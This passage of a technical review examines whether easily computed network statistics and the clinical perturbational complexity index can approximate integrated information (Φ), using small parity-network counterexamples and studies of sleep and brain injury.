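In this model, a neuron without input is always off at the next step, so it adds nothing to the summed variance and halves the number of reachable states. Every feedforward network has at least one such neuron. All neurons in the chain are also off within six steps of each reset, so at least 59 of every 65 recorded steps show no activity, which lowers the chain's state entropy and Lempel–Ziv complexity. All these measures separate the chain from the ring without detecting integration itself. If the chain's first neuron received random input from outside, all 64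 states would be reachable and the summed variance would be 1.5, as in the ring, but the chain would still be feedforward.

The remaining networks are harder to rank because nearly all of them have some integration and differ only in how much. Marshall and colleagues had already studied a similar set, 56 small simulated agents whose three or four internal neurons had evolved under selection for high Φ3.0, so none was feedforward. After adjusting for the number of neurons, they found that mean Φ3.0 had a Pearson correlation of 0.668 with reachable states and 0.452 with summed variance. Nilsen and colleagues attribute these lower correlations to the agents' neurons, which could follow any logical rule, not just a threshold. The absence of networks with a Φ3.0 of 0 explains them at least as well, since removing such networks from Nilsen and colleagues' own data had a similar effect.

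### What low and high scores predict

For most of the measures that are easier to compute, networks with low scores nearly always had a low peak Φ3.0, while networks with high scores had peak values ranging from low to high. State entropy, stochastic interaction and mutual information did not show this pattern.

Marshall and colleagues had proved a result that accounts for part of the asymmetry. If D₁ is the number of reachable states of a network of n neurons, then

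mean Φ3.0 ≤ (2^n − 1) · (n/2) · ( nD₁/2^(n+1) + 2D₂ )

The first term in the brackets limits how much information a state can give about its causes. In a network without noise, each unreachable state leaves some other state with an extra predecessor, and a state with several possible predecessors gives less information about the past. The second term limits information about effects, because a neuron whose next value hardly ever varies leaves little to predict. Low D₁ and D₂ therefore keep the mean Φ3.0 low. High values only raise its upper limit, and how close a network gets to that limit depends on how integrated it is.

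The ceiling is too high to be useful as a number. It is 756 for the six-neuron chain, whose actual value is 0, and 1,134 for the ring, whose actual value is 1. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that no system can reach it. The inequality explains the direction of the asymmetry, but the close relationship at low scores is an empirical finding about these networks.

The ring has the most reachable states and the highest summed variance possible for six neurons, yet some networks with lower scores on both have a higher Φ3.0. Decoder-based Φ is high for a cluster of networks whose peak Φ3.0 is low. Nilsen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the two measures cut networks differently. Φ3.0 cuts connections in one direction only, so a feedforward network loses nothing if the cut is made against the direction of its connections. Decoder-based Φ separates the parts completely, so it can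 detect a loss even in a feedforward network.

They conclude that reachable states, decoder-based Φ and perhaps Lempel–Ziv complexity could help compare groups of networks or identify networks with low Φ3.0, but are unreliable for a single network.

### From state to state

None of the easily computed measures could track how Φ3.0 changed from one state of a network to the next. The number of reachable states and the summed variance each have one value for the whole network, so they cannot vary with its state. Nilsen and colleagues also calculated the measures based on recordings from only the run that followed each reset. The rank correlations of these measures with the Φ3.0 of the starting state ranged from −0.08 for decoder-based Φ to 0.41 for Lempel–Ziv complexity.

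Tsuchiya pointed out in review that the reset no longer influences most of the activity in runs of this length. Two starting states that lead into the same cycle give almost the same record, even if their Φ3.0 differs. The clearest case is an unreachable state, which has no possible cause within the network. Its Φ3.0 is therefore zero, but the run that starts from it can be as varied as any other. Shorter runs might do better, though nobody knows how many steps of such a network correspond to a given stretch of brain activity.

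Marshall and colleagues proved a result that may help with large systems. If the spread of Φ3.0 across states grows more slowly than its mean, almost every state of a system with a very high mean has a Φ3.0 close to that mean. A good measure of the mean would then be enough to estimate Φ3.0 for almost any state of such a system. It is unknown whether real systems meet this condition.

### Larger and noisier networks

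Noise makes the number of reachable states, the best of the easily computed measures, useless in its original form. If every neuron has even a small chance of error, every state can follow every other, so all networks of the same size have the same number of reachable states. An experimenter could instead count the states that occur in a recording, but that number grows with the length of the recording. Summed variance remains well defined, but it reaches its maximum in a set of unconnected neurons that switch on and off at random, which has a Φ3.0 of zero. Lempel–Ziv complexity likewise cannot distinguish noise from complex interaction, which matters for its use in patients.

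Nilsen and colleagues also note that they did not vary the neurons' thresholds or add noise, and that their networks were random, whereas brains evolved in contact with an environment. The easily computed measures might do better or worse in networks that are all known to be integrated.

Hosaka trained a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that takes a wiring diagram as its input, to predict Φ3.0 in noisy networks of five to seven neurons. The model received every connection weight, the noise level and several properties of each neuron. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.745 with the exact values, and 0.68 when it was trained only on smaller networks and tested on seven-neuron ones. It was least accurate when Φ3.0 was high, and in the second test it tended to underestimate high values. Removing the only input that depended on the network's current state lowered the first correlation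 only to 0.706, so the predictions depended mostly on the network rather than its state. A single summary statistic is unlikely to predict Φ3.0 accurately in such networks if a flexible model with the complete wiring diagram does no better than this.

### Tests against version 4.0

No one seems to have repeated the comparison on a similar scale for version 4.0 of the theory, and the 2019 correlations may not hold for that version. Albantakis and colleagues changed the measure of difference, and they calculate φ for the system before analysing its subsets. They also divide each loss by the largest loss possible for that cut, so the search no longer defaults to cutting off single units, the behaviour that "cut one" assumes.

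Under the 2026 refinement, all 2,032 networks would score zero because they are deterministic, so no measure could rank them. A new test would need noisy networks, in which the number of reachable states is uninformative.

Two papers give reasons to expect some relationship between the original version 4.0 and simple statistics. According to *System Integrated Information*, a system's potential for integration depends on how deterministic it is and on how many states lead to the same next state. In a network without noise, the number of reachable states reflects the second factor. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023) closely relates both φ and the loss from any cut to the number of causal connections, a statistic that would take even less computation to test.

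*Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) compares a few tiny networks. Version 4.0 gives a pair of neurons that copy each other a higher value than a pair in which one neuron computes AND and the other XOR (on when exactly one input is on). A pair that computes AND and OR gets zero. The paper treats this as a defect because synergy, the information available only from both inputs together, runs in the opposite direction. Reachable states and summed variance agree with version 4.0 here. The copying pair has four reachable states and a summed variance of 0.5, while the other two pairs have three states each and summed variances of 0.44 and 0.38. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern.

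The jumps in φ that He and colleagues studied make it hard to approximate with any smooth statistic. In one noisy network of four parity units (units that signal whether an odd number of their inputs are on), an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability reduces φ from 1.13 to 0.33 bits. If the network starts from all states equally often, every parity unit is on half the time whatever its reliability, so mean activity and summed variance do not change. Even a nearly perfect model of a network can give an inaccurate φ near such a jump. When He and colleagues fitted models to 262,144 observed transitions, the models predicted the next state almost perfectly, but 1% of the fits gave a φ that was off by more than 20%.

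The most direct comparison of Φ with mean activity comes from recorded neurons. Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, divided the neurons in each recording into four groups and counted a group as on in any time window when at least one of its neurons fired. Four groups have 16 joint states, few enough to estimate the probabilities of transitions between them and calculate capital Φ as defined in version 4.0 of integrated information theory.

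| Condition | Correlation of Φ with firing rate, mouse visual cortex | Correlation of Φ with firing rate, rat frontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| REM sleep | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.36 | −0.29 |
| All together | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Within single conditions, only the two high values in the frontal cortex were statistically significant. Firing rate therefore tracked Φ well in the frontal cortex during two of the three conditions, and poorly elsewhere. Onoda also deleted spikes at random to equalize firing rates across conditions. In the visual cortex, the difference in Φ between waking and non-REM sleep was then no longer significant. In the frontal cortex, Φ remained clearly lower in non-REM than in REM sleep, so firing rate could not account for that difference.

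Onoda's other control also bears on correlations. Shuffling the order of the joint states in the visual cortex recordings preserves how often each group is on and how often any two are on together, but it reduced Φ to nearly zero in every condition.

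## Networks with the same statistics and different information

Onoda's shuffle scrambled a recording in a way that kept its same-time statistics but nearly eliminated its Φ. Even without shuffling, two networks can have the same means and correlations but carry different amounts of information. One such pair proves that no formula can calculate the information from those statistics, because it would have to return two answers for the same input. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable from the measurements. Some further measurement can usually distinguish the two networks, but the effort it takes varies a lot.

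### Three neurons that obey a parity rule

The simplest example is a pair of three-neuron networks. In the first, each neuron is on half the time, independently of the others, so all eight states have a probability of 1/8. In the second, only the four states with an even number of active neurons occur (000, 011, 101 and 110), each with a probability of 1/4.

| | Independent | Even parity |
|---|---|---|
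| Mean activity of each neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that two given neurons are both on | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that all three are on | 0.125 | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | 3 | 2 |
| Entropy of one neuron given the other two (bits) | 1 | 0 |

Any two neurons in the parity network look independent, yet together they determine the third. The pairwise maximum-entropy model gives 3 bits for both networks, which is a valid upper bound on the parity network's entropy but 1 bit too high. The probability that all three neurons are on, a third-order moment, distinguishes the two networks. So does the distribution of the number of active neurons, which Tkačik and colleagues added to their model of the retina.

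A single parity rule removes only one bit, however many neurons obey it, and one bit out of a hundred hardly matters. Several overlapping rules can remove nearly all of the entropy. Albanna, Hillar and colleagues (2012), in *Minimum and Maximum Entropy Distributions for Binary Systems*, worked out how low it can go. Fixing the means and pairwise moments of N neurons, and requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, imposes 1 + N(N + 1)/2 linear conditions on the 2^N state probabilities. If any distribution meets these conditions, so does one that uses no more states than there are conditions. Hence

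lowest possible entropy ≤ log₂(1 + N(N + 1)/2)

For 100 neurons this is 12.3 bits, whatever the means and correlations are. The highest possible entropy usually grows in proportion to N.

| Mean activity | Probability that a pair is on | Highest entropy of 100 neurons (bits) | Entropy of another network with the same moments (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 46.5 to 46.9 | 12.3 or less |

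Albanna and colleagues chose the means and correlations in the second row to resemble those of retinal cells. In the first row, the two networks also have the same statistics for every triplet of neurons. One way to build the 8-bit network is to flip eight coins at each time step and have each neuron fire if the first coin and its own subset of the other seven show an odd number of heads. The seven coins have 128 subsets, enough for each of the 100 neurons to have a different one. Any three neurons are then independent, but all 100 depend on the same eight coins.

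Fourth-order moments would expose this network, since about one in 125 groups of four neurons always has an even number of active members. Looking for repeated states is a much easier test. The network has only 256 states, so a recording of 20 time bins is more likely than not to contain a repeat, while a recording of the same length from 100 independent neurons would almost never contain one. The raw recording can therefore clearly show low entropy that the means, pairs and triplets don't reveal.

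### A rule that lagged correlations miss

Lagged correlations would seem to help with information that passes from one moment to the next, but parity can hide that too. The second illustration compares three neurons that flip fair coins at every step with three that follow a fixed rule:

next x₁ = x₁ XOR x₂

next x₂ = x₂ XOR x₃

next x₃ = x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Suppose every run starts in one of the eight states, chosen uniformly at random. Under the rule, each state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so all eight remain equally likely at every later step.

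| | Coin flips | XOR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activity of each neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All same-time correlations | 0 | 0 |
| All nine one-step lagged correlations | 0 | 0 |
| Information between successive states (bits) | 0 | 3 |
| Average Φ, by Demichev's formula (bits) | 0 | 2 |

The lagged correlations are zero because no neuron's next value depends on one neuron alone. Someone who knows x₁ but not x₂ can only guess the next x₁. In both networks, the RMS lagged correlation is therefore zero and Demichev's coefficient k is undefined (0/0).

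Without noise, the zero correlations depend on the random start. From any fixed start, the XOR network either stays at 000 forever or cycles through the other seven states, and in that cycle every one of these correlations is −1/6, except a neuron's with itself at the same moment. A little noise removes this dependence. If each neuron follows its rule 99% of the time, a long recording contains all eight states equally often. The correlations are again exactly zero in the long run, and the information is still 2.76 bits.

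A third-order moment across time distinguishes the two networks. Neurons 1 and 2 are both on, with neuron 1 on at the next step, in an eighth of cases for the coins and never under the noiseless rule. Measuring a pairwise correlation across two steps also distinguishes them and takes less computation. Applying the rule twice sets neuron 2 to the state neuron 1 had two steps earlier, so the correlation between those states is 1. But larger networks can follow parity rules that keep all pairwise correlations across time at zero for many more steps.

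An experimenter who can control the neurons has another option, but forcing just one neuron may not reveal its effect on single neurons. Forcing neuron 2 on while the others remain random leaves every neuron on half the time at the next step, just as in the coin network. The effect appears once the experimenter also fixes another neuron. With neuron 1 fixed, changing neuron 2 changes neuron 1's next value, and with neuron 3 fixed, it changes neuron 2's own next value. With both fixed, it changes the next value of all three.

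### The same prediction from the present state

Both illustrations rely on rules that make single neurons uninformative. Tanabe gives a pair of three-neuron networks in which every neuron copies one other neuron, or itself, with reliability η. In the first network, the three neurons copy each other around a ring. In the second, two neurons copy each other and the third copies itself. Both networks are small, noisy versions of the N-rooks networks that Metzner and colleagues found.

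If all three neurons are on, every neuron's input is on in both networks. Each neuron is then on at the next step with probability η, so each of the eight possible next states has the same probability in one network as in the other. At η = 0.75, each network stays fully active with probability 0.42. Tanabe also calculated the networks' information under a uniform distribution of states, and φ for the state with all neurons on.

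| η = 0.75 | Ring | Pair and self-connected neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same-time correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Lagged correlations of 0.5 | 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 | 1→2, 2→1, 3→3 |
| RMS lagged correlation | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Conditional entropy of the next state (bits) | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| Information between successive states (bits) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| φ of the whole network (ibits) | 0.49 | 0 |

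The second network has a φ of zero because nothing passes between the pair and the third neuron, so separating them loses no information. The network is still partly integrated, since the pair on its own has a φ of 0.66, which is higher than that of the whole ring.

The full table of lagged correlations distinguishes these networks, but its average does not, as with the Gaussian systems described earlier. Tanabe adds that even the probabilities of everything the network could do next may not determine φ. Although φ belongs to a particular state, it also depends on what the network would have done from states it is not in. Starting from 110 instead of 111 reveals the difference between the two networks. The ring's most likely next state is then 011, with a probability of 0.42, while the other network reaches 011 with a probability of only 0.05.

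Tanabe built the pair to examine expected free energy, a score that theories of active inference use to compare predicted states with preferred ones. For any given preferences, the score depends only on the predictions, so it is equal in the two networks. Mayama and colleagues found a high correlation between their measure of integration and Bayesian surprise in cultured neurons. Tanabe does not dispute such findings, and two quantities can correlate across a set of networks without one determining the other.

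The ring also shows how far φ can diverge from the total information as a network grows. For a ring of n neurons in this state,

φ = min{ 2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η }

The first term contains a 2 because the minimum information partition cuts two of the ring's connections, however long the ring is. At the reliability that maximises φ, growing the ring from 3 to 10 neurons raises φ from 0.82 to 0.94 ibits and the information between successive states from 1.0 to 6.6 bits. φ stays below 1 ibit in any finite ring.

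### The same behaviour from different wiring

He and colleagues constructed two networks that no test of inputs and outputs at a given delay can tell apart. The first is recurrent, meaning its connections form loops. It has four noisy units, each of which computes the parity of the other three. Their probabilities of computing it correctly are 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The second is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel one way. Its first unit outputs 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it with a probability of 0.697.

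The experimenter sets the first unit, waits two steps, and reads the first unit of the recurrent network or the third unit of the chain. In the recurrent network, the input's value reaches the output along three routes, one through each of the other units. Every other unit's starting value arrives along two routes and cancels, because adding a value to a parity twice changes nothing. The output is therefore a noisy copy of the input that matches it 57.8% of the time from any starting state. The chain's reliability is chosen to give exactly the same percentage.

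| | Recurrent network | Feed-forward chain |
|---|---|---|
| Output equals input after two steps | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Mean activity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RMS lagged correlation, one step | 0 | 0.17 |
| Information between successive states (bits) | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| φ (bits) | 0.28 | 0 |

The three middle rows follow from the rules of the two networks, with all states equally likely. Correlation ranks these networks in the wrong order for integration, which is worse than a tie. The network with no integration has the higher RMS lagged correlation, because a copying unit correlates with its input and a parity unit does not correlate with any single input.

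Repeating the input–output test cannot distinguish the recurrent network from its feed-forward twin. He and colleagues proved that a procedure with a 5% false-positive rate would declare the recurrent network integrated at most 5% of the time, after any number of trials. They also showed that every recurrent network has such a twin for any delay chosen in advance. The twin contains one copy of the network's neurons for each time step, and each copy feeds the next.

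Recording one interior unit, even with a sensor that errs 10% of the time, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reaches those odds in about four trials. Measuring the output at a different delay also distinguishes the networks, because they match only at two steps. At one step, their output probabilities differ by up to 0.48.

### Neurons that nobody records

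Most recordings miss some neurons. He and colleagues examined the four parity units again, this time assuming an experimenter can set all four but record only three, one step later. The fourth unit's next value has no time to affect the others, so moments of every order among the three recorded units are the same whether the fourth is perfectly reliable or completely random.

φ depends heavily on that reliability. If the recorded units are each correct 82.2% of the time, φ can be anything from 0 to 1.13 bits. This sets a limit on any estimate. If two networks produce identical data and their φ differs by D, a 95% confidence interval must have an average width of at least 0.9D, which is 1.02 bits here. The largest φ that any four-unit network can have is 1.21 bits. The extreme value of 1.13 requires all four units to be exactly equally reliable, so this case is the worst of those studied.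 With recorded reliabilities of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, and no exact ties, the interval must still be at least 0.30 bits wide.

For one hidden unit, reading the network a step later solves the problem in principle, since the hidden unit has by then influenced the others. With two hidden units, a later reading no longer helps. A unit's fidelity is 2p − 1, where p is its reliability, so a coin-flipping unit has a fidelity of 0 and a perfect one has 1. In networks where every parity unit reads all the others, He and colleagues proved that the recorded units depend on the hidden ones only through the product of their fidelities. For example, hidden fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8 give the same recordings, of any length, as 0.5 and 0.64. In the five-unit network they studied, this leaves about a third of φ undetermined.

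An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by setting one of the hidden units to a chosen value during the run. The recordings then differ by at most about 0.02 in the probability of any outcome, so detecting the difference takes many trials. Without the intervention, longer recordings would never distinguish the cases. Pérez-Reche states the general rule that observation alone cannot uniquely establish a mechanism without structural assumptions, sufficiently detailed dynamics or interventions. Moments from a passive recording are therefore limited both because they only summarise the data and because the data may not identify the mechanism.

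### Why φ jumps

Even with complete access to the network, φ can still jump when a tiny change in the network switches the selected cut. This happens if the two cuts have the same loss per severed connection but sever different numbers of connections, so their total losses differ.

The parity network from the last section, with four equally reliable units, shows this clearly. Cutting all the inputs to a unit turns it into a coin flip. At a reliability of 0.822, the possible cuts include these:

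| Units turned into coin flips | Connections severed | Total loss (bits) | Loss per connection (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.328 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.656 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.984 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.312 | 0.109 |

All four rows tie, and the standard software breaks ties by choosing the largest total. The cap in the 2026 version of φ then lowers the value from 1.312 to 1.129 bits. If one unit becomes even slightly less reliable than the others, cutting off that unit alone has the smallest loss per connection, which explains the drop to 0.33 bits described earlier.

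He and colleagues proved that the same thing happens without an exact tie among four identical units, in another parity network whose units all have different reliabilities. Three units are correct with probabilities of 0.801, 0.889 and 0.824. When the remaining unit's reliability rises from 0.757 to 0.759, the selected cut changes from one that severs 3 connections to one that severs 10, and φ rises from 0.27 to 0.89 bits. The jump persists when all 64 transition probabilities of the network can vary independently.

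No smooth function of moments can reproduce such a jump. A moment measured a fixed number of steps after a fixed start is a sum of products of the network's probabilities, so it changes smoothly when they do, and so does any smooth function of such moments. This applies to moments of every order and lag, so adding more of them to the formula does not help. In the parity network just described, with all states equally likely, the usual proxies (means, same-time correlations and one-step lagged correlations) are exactly the same on both sides of the jump.

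To jump in the right place, a formula with a built-in switch would need the loss per connection of the competing cuts, which is the calculation that a proxy is supposed to avoid. Testing the size of φ near the switching point also takes a great deal of data. Suppose an experimenter wants to establish, at the 5% level, that φ is above 0.5 bits in the second network, and the last unit's reliability is 0.0005 above the switching point. The true φ is then almost 0.9 bits, but a procedure that is certain to reach the right answer needs at least 5 million observed transitions on average. Halving the distance to the switching point quadruples that number.

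Of the 849 jumps that He and colleagues found in random networks, 720 came from a change of cut. The other 129 came from an earlier selection step, when the past or next state that the present state most strongly specifies changed. All but one of these 129 took φ to or from zero.

In the parity networks, a variant of φ that selects and reports the same total loss has no jumps, so the jumps in φ do not show that integration itself is erratic. Capital Φ, which sums over the whole cause–effect structure, changed by only 0.02% in the four-unit example when one unit's reliability fell by 0.0001. Capital Φ may therefore be easier to approximate with a proxy, at least at these points.

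### Are such networks rare?

Someone who favors using mean activity and pairwise correlations could accept all these examples and still argue that real networks are different. Most of the examples depend on parity, exact symmetry or a carefully matched delay. There is no obvious reason why evolution or training would produce networks with information that pairwise correlations miss, and a proxy only has to work on the networks that people study.

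Merchan and Nemenman (2015), in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models*, give the best support for this reply. They started from the three-neuron parity network, in which neuron 3 is neuron 1 XOR neuron 2, and added more parity rules. If neuron 4 is neuron 2 XOR neuron 3, it always equals neuron 1. If neuron 5 is neuron 2 XOR neuron 4, it always equals neuron 3. Two of the three rules now appear as perfect pairwise correlations, so parity is hardest to detect from pairwise correlations when a network has few such rules. The true entropy of the five neurons is 2 bits, while the pairwise model gives 3 bits and means alone give 5.

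To test whether this holds for noisy networks, they generated thousands of random networks of 10 to 22 neurons, each with only three-neuron or only four-neuron interactions. They then fitted pairwise models, which contain neither kind of interaction. The next table gives the results for four-neuron interactions.

| True entropy per neuron (bits) | Overestimate by the pairwise model (bits per neuron) |
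|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.006 |

Merchan and Nemenman describe the fit as quite good even in some of the worst cases, because the error almost never exceeded 0.3 bits per neuron. That description is generous, since an error of that size is about half the true entropy. At low entropy, the pairwise model is accurate to within a few percent, although the networks still move among many quite different states. For a given entropy, the model fit better when interactions were denser and stronger. They suggest this is because strong constraints leave many pairs correlated by chance, and those correlations account for most of the structure. They did not establish that this is why pairwise models fit biological recordings.

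Albanna and colleagues interpret good fits differently. Means and correlations permit an enormous range of entropies, so when a pairwise model matches the entropy of a large population, the match is not a mathematical necessity and reflects something about the population. If Merchan and Nemenman are right, it may show only that the neurons interact densely. Either view supports using means and correlations to estimate same-time entropy, since the higher-order structure found in recordings has so far been modest. Neither study tested φ or information between successive states.

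How rare such cases are also depends on which networks one counts. Among all the ways to connect n neurons so that each copies exactly one and is copied by exactly one, only one in n forms a single ring. With ten neurons, 90% of these wirings have a whole-network φ of zero, and all of them have the same average statistics as the ring. Training doesn't generally rule out such cases either, since networks can learn parity when a task requires it. He et al. trained 40 small recurrent networks to keep a running parity of their inputs, and all reached 100% accuracy.

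Pérez-Reche argues that whether a simpler model can replace a more complex one depends on which models are admissible, what they must reproduce and how exactly. Similarly, anyone defending a proxy has to specify the class of networks, the information measure and the acceptable error, and then show that any two networks in the class with nearly equal statistics also have nearly equal information. A high correlation between the proxy and the measure across a random sample of networks is not enough, because the sample may miss the pair that violates this condition most. A more convincing test would search for that pair by adjusting two small networks within the class to keep their means and pairwise correlations equal while driving their information as far apart as possible. If the largest gap stayed small, and an argument showed why it would not grow with network size, the proxy would be an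 approximation to the measure for that class.

Some restrictions narrow the range. Albanna and colleagues considered populations in which all states with the same number of active neurons are equally likely, as in Carcamo and Lynn's two-number model. Their calculations for up to 200 neurons indicate that the lowest possible entropy of such populations grows in proportion to N rather than log N. But this symmetry imposes exponentially many extra constraints, and real neurons with different firing rates violate it.

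Anyone defending the proxy also needs a way to tell that a new network belongs to the class without calculating its information, for example from its wiring or training. If the proxy is to track the effect of a drug or a change in noise, the altered network must belong to the class too. For φ, either the class must also exclude networks near a jump, or the acceptable error must be larger than the jumps, most of which changed φ by at least a quarter.

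## What the proxies show about cognition and consciousness

Even if mean activity or pairwise correlation tracked an information measure perfectly, that would not show that the measure describes anything about a network's cognition or consciousness. Demichev assumed this link when calling information measures important for quantifying cognitive abilities. Inferring an ability or experience from either statistic takes two steps, first from the statistic to the information measure and then from the measure to the ability or experience.

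### What each step needs

The usual argument for the second step relies on differentiation and integration. Barrett and colleagues trace it to a hypothesis that Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in the late 1990s. Every experience is one of a vast number of possible experiences, and it is also a single whole, so the brain activity behind it should be both varied and unified. Similarly, for cognition, a network needs many distinguishable states to represent many situations, and it has to combine information from its parts to respond to a situation as a whole.

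This makes a link plausible, but there are counterexamples in both directions. The N-rooks networks of Metzner and colleagues carry the most information possible between successive states, although each neuron only copies or inverts a single input. The feed-forward networks that He and colleagues built have a φ of zero, yet at the chosen delay they respond to inputs exactly as their recurrent counterparts do. φ therefore cannot measure ability if ability means what a network can do with its inputs.

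To show that a proxy approximates an information measure, researchers need to compare it with exact values or bound the error. To link the measure to cognition or consciousness, they also need to show that it predicts something they can establish independently, such as accuracy on a task, the effect of damage or a person's report of having been conscious.

Good evidence for each step may still not be enough, because two variables that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. If a statistic correlates at 0.7 with an information measure, and the measure correlates at 0.7 with an ability, the correlation between the statistic and the ability can be anything from −0.02 to 1. If both correlations are 0.8, the lower limit is still only 0.28. A researcher can avoid this problem by testing the statistic directly against the ability or experience, since it then no longer matters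 how well the statistic tracks the information measure.

### A magnetic pulse and its echo

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is the best-known example of this direct route. Researchers use it to look for consciousness in people with severe brain injuries, who may be aware but unable to understand a request or move. According to the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, direct stimulation of the cortex bypasses the senses and muscles and requires no task from the patient.

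*Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the calculation:

1. A coil at the scalp sends magnetic pulses into one area of the cortex, while electrodes (62 in that study) record the electrical response for 300 milliseconds after a pulse.
2. A computer estimates where in the cortex the recorded signals came from.
3. A statistical test turns the result into a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever and whenever the pulse produced a significant response.
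4. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm counts the distinct patterns in the table, and the computer normalises the count.

The usual normalisation is

PCI = c log₂ L / (L h(p))

where c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of entries in the table, p is the share of entries that are 1, and h(p) is again the entropy of a two-way choice. A random table has about L h(p)/log₂ L patterns, so its PCI is about 1. For 100 locations and 300 time points with half of the entries active, that is roughly 2,000 patterns. If all 100 locations switched on and off together, the share of active entries could still be one half, but the table would contain far fewer patterns. Dividing by h(p) largely removes the effect of mean activity, which the index therefore does not reflect.

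The index can be low because the response stays near the coil, which suggests that cortical areas do not interact much, or because it spreads widely but looks the same everywhere. The index is high only when the response spreads and differs from place to place, so researchers regard a high value as evidence of both integration and differentiation.

Noise alone can produce high Lempel–Ziv complexity, but PCI largely avoids this because its statistical test keeps only activity that the pulse reliably evokes. Stimulation also provides information that a passive recording may lack. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* notes that similar patterns of activity can occur in conscious and unconscious conditions, and that stimulation can reveal differences in how the activity spreads and recombines.

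### How accurate PCI is

PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, according to Barrett and colleagues. The review *Utilization of Single-Pulse Transcranial-Evoked Potentials in Neurological and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* lists tests of PCI in healthy people while awake, asleep, and under the anaesthetics propofol, xenon and ketamine. It also describes PCI-ST, a newer variant that is much faster to compute and performs about as well.

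The studies of brain injury compare two diagnoses that doctors make from behaviour. Patients in a minimally conscious state show limited but definite signs of awareness, while patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, or the vegetative state, open their eyes but show no such signs. In the index's original 2013 study, values ranged from 0.19 to 0.31 for the vegetative state and from 0.32 to 0.49 for the minimally conscious state.

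*Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* summarises a larger study of 38 minimally conscious and 43 unresponsive patients, in which PCI detected 94% of the minimally conscious patients. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* tested an independent sample of 24 patients, using each patient's highest PCI across stimulation sites and a cut-off that earlier researchers had validated on a benchmark population. Of the 12 minimally conscious patients, 11 (92%) were above the cut-off. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to nearly 100%, compared with about 82% to 99% for the larger study.

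A test's accuracy depends on its false-alarm rate as well as its sensitivity. In the smaller sample, 4 of the 11 unresponsive patients also had values above the cut-off. These may be false alarms, or the patients may have been conscious but unable to show it, which is the possibility that PCI is meant to detect. Because these patients show no behavioural signs of consciousness, their behaviour cannot reveal which explanation is correct. The false-alarm rate among such patients is therefore unknown, even if the index separates waking from deep sleep very well in healthy people.

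A low PCI is easier to interpret. Suppose doctors estimate a 30% chance that an unresponsive patient is conscious, and that 8% of conscious patients and all unconscious ones score below the cut-off. A low PCI then reduces the chance to about 3%. This calculation assumes that covertly conscious patients respond to the pulse much as minimally conscious ones do, which nobody can check directly.

All these studies compared PCI with behaviour, reports or known conditions such as sleep, and never with Φ. PCI can therefore be a good indicator of consciousness in humans without approximating Φ. Lempel–Ziv complexity did track Φ3.0 to some extent in the small networks of Nilsen and colleagues, but the clinical evidence does not depend on that result. Because the clinical studies did not test PCI against Φ, they also give little support to the mathematics of integrated information theory. Barrett and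 colleagues consider the PCI results encouraging for the theory and doubt that anyone would have developed the index without it. But they say the results fit weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably also global neuronal workspace theory, a rival theory in which consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely.

### Why nobody has approximated Φ in a brain

Barrett and colleagues go further and argue that researchers cannot approximate a brain's Φ, because the theory's formulas do not define it. The difficulty begins with graining, their term for choosing how to divide matter into components, how long a time step lasts and which states each component can be in. The theory requires the grainings that maximise φ and Φ, so researchers would have to compare all possible grainings.

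Some of these grainings have memory, meaning that the next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one. For example, a component might cycle through states A, B and C while a device shows only "A" or "not A". When the device shows "not A", the next reading will be "not A" again if the previous reading was "A", and "A" otherwise. The present reading alone therefore does not determine the probability of the next one, which the formulas for φ and Φ require. A single graining with memory is enough to leave the comparison undefined, and the usual grainings of brain activity have memory.

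One possible repair is to treat all past histories as equally likely. Barrett and colleagues reply that the result does not always settle on a value as the history gets longer, for example in a random walk. Continuous quantities such as voltages cause a separate problem, because the formulas need a uniform distribution over states.

A researcher can still choose one graining and calculate Φ for it, as Onoda did by sorting recorded neurons into four groups. The result is the Φ of a four-unit model of the recording. It is at most a proxy for the quantity that the theory identifies with consciousness, because nobody has searched the other grainings or knows how much their values differ from this one. Barrett and colleagues conclude that no one has computed the theory's measures for any real physical system. In their view, the proxies applied to brain data reflect at most two of the six properties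 of experience on which the theory is based.

Integrated information theory has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, experience is identical to the theory's mathematical quantities in every physical system. In the weak version, researchers look only for informational measures that help explain differences in consciousness in particular experiments. PCI supports the weak version, which doesn't need a well-defined Φ.

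### What the theory's proponents claim

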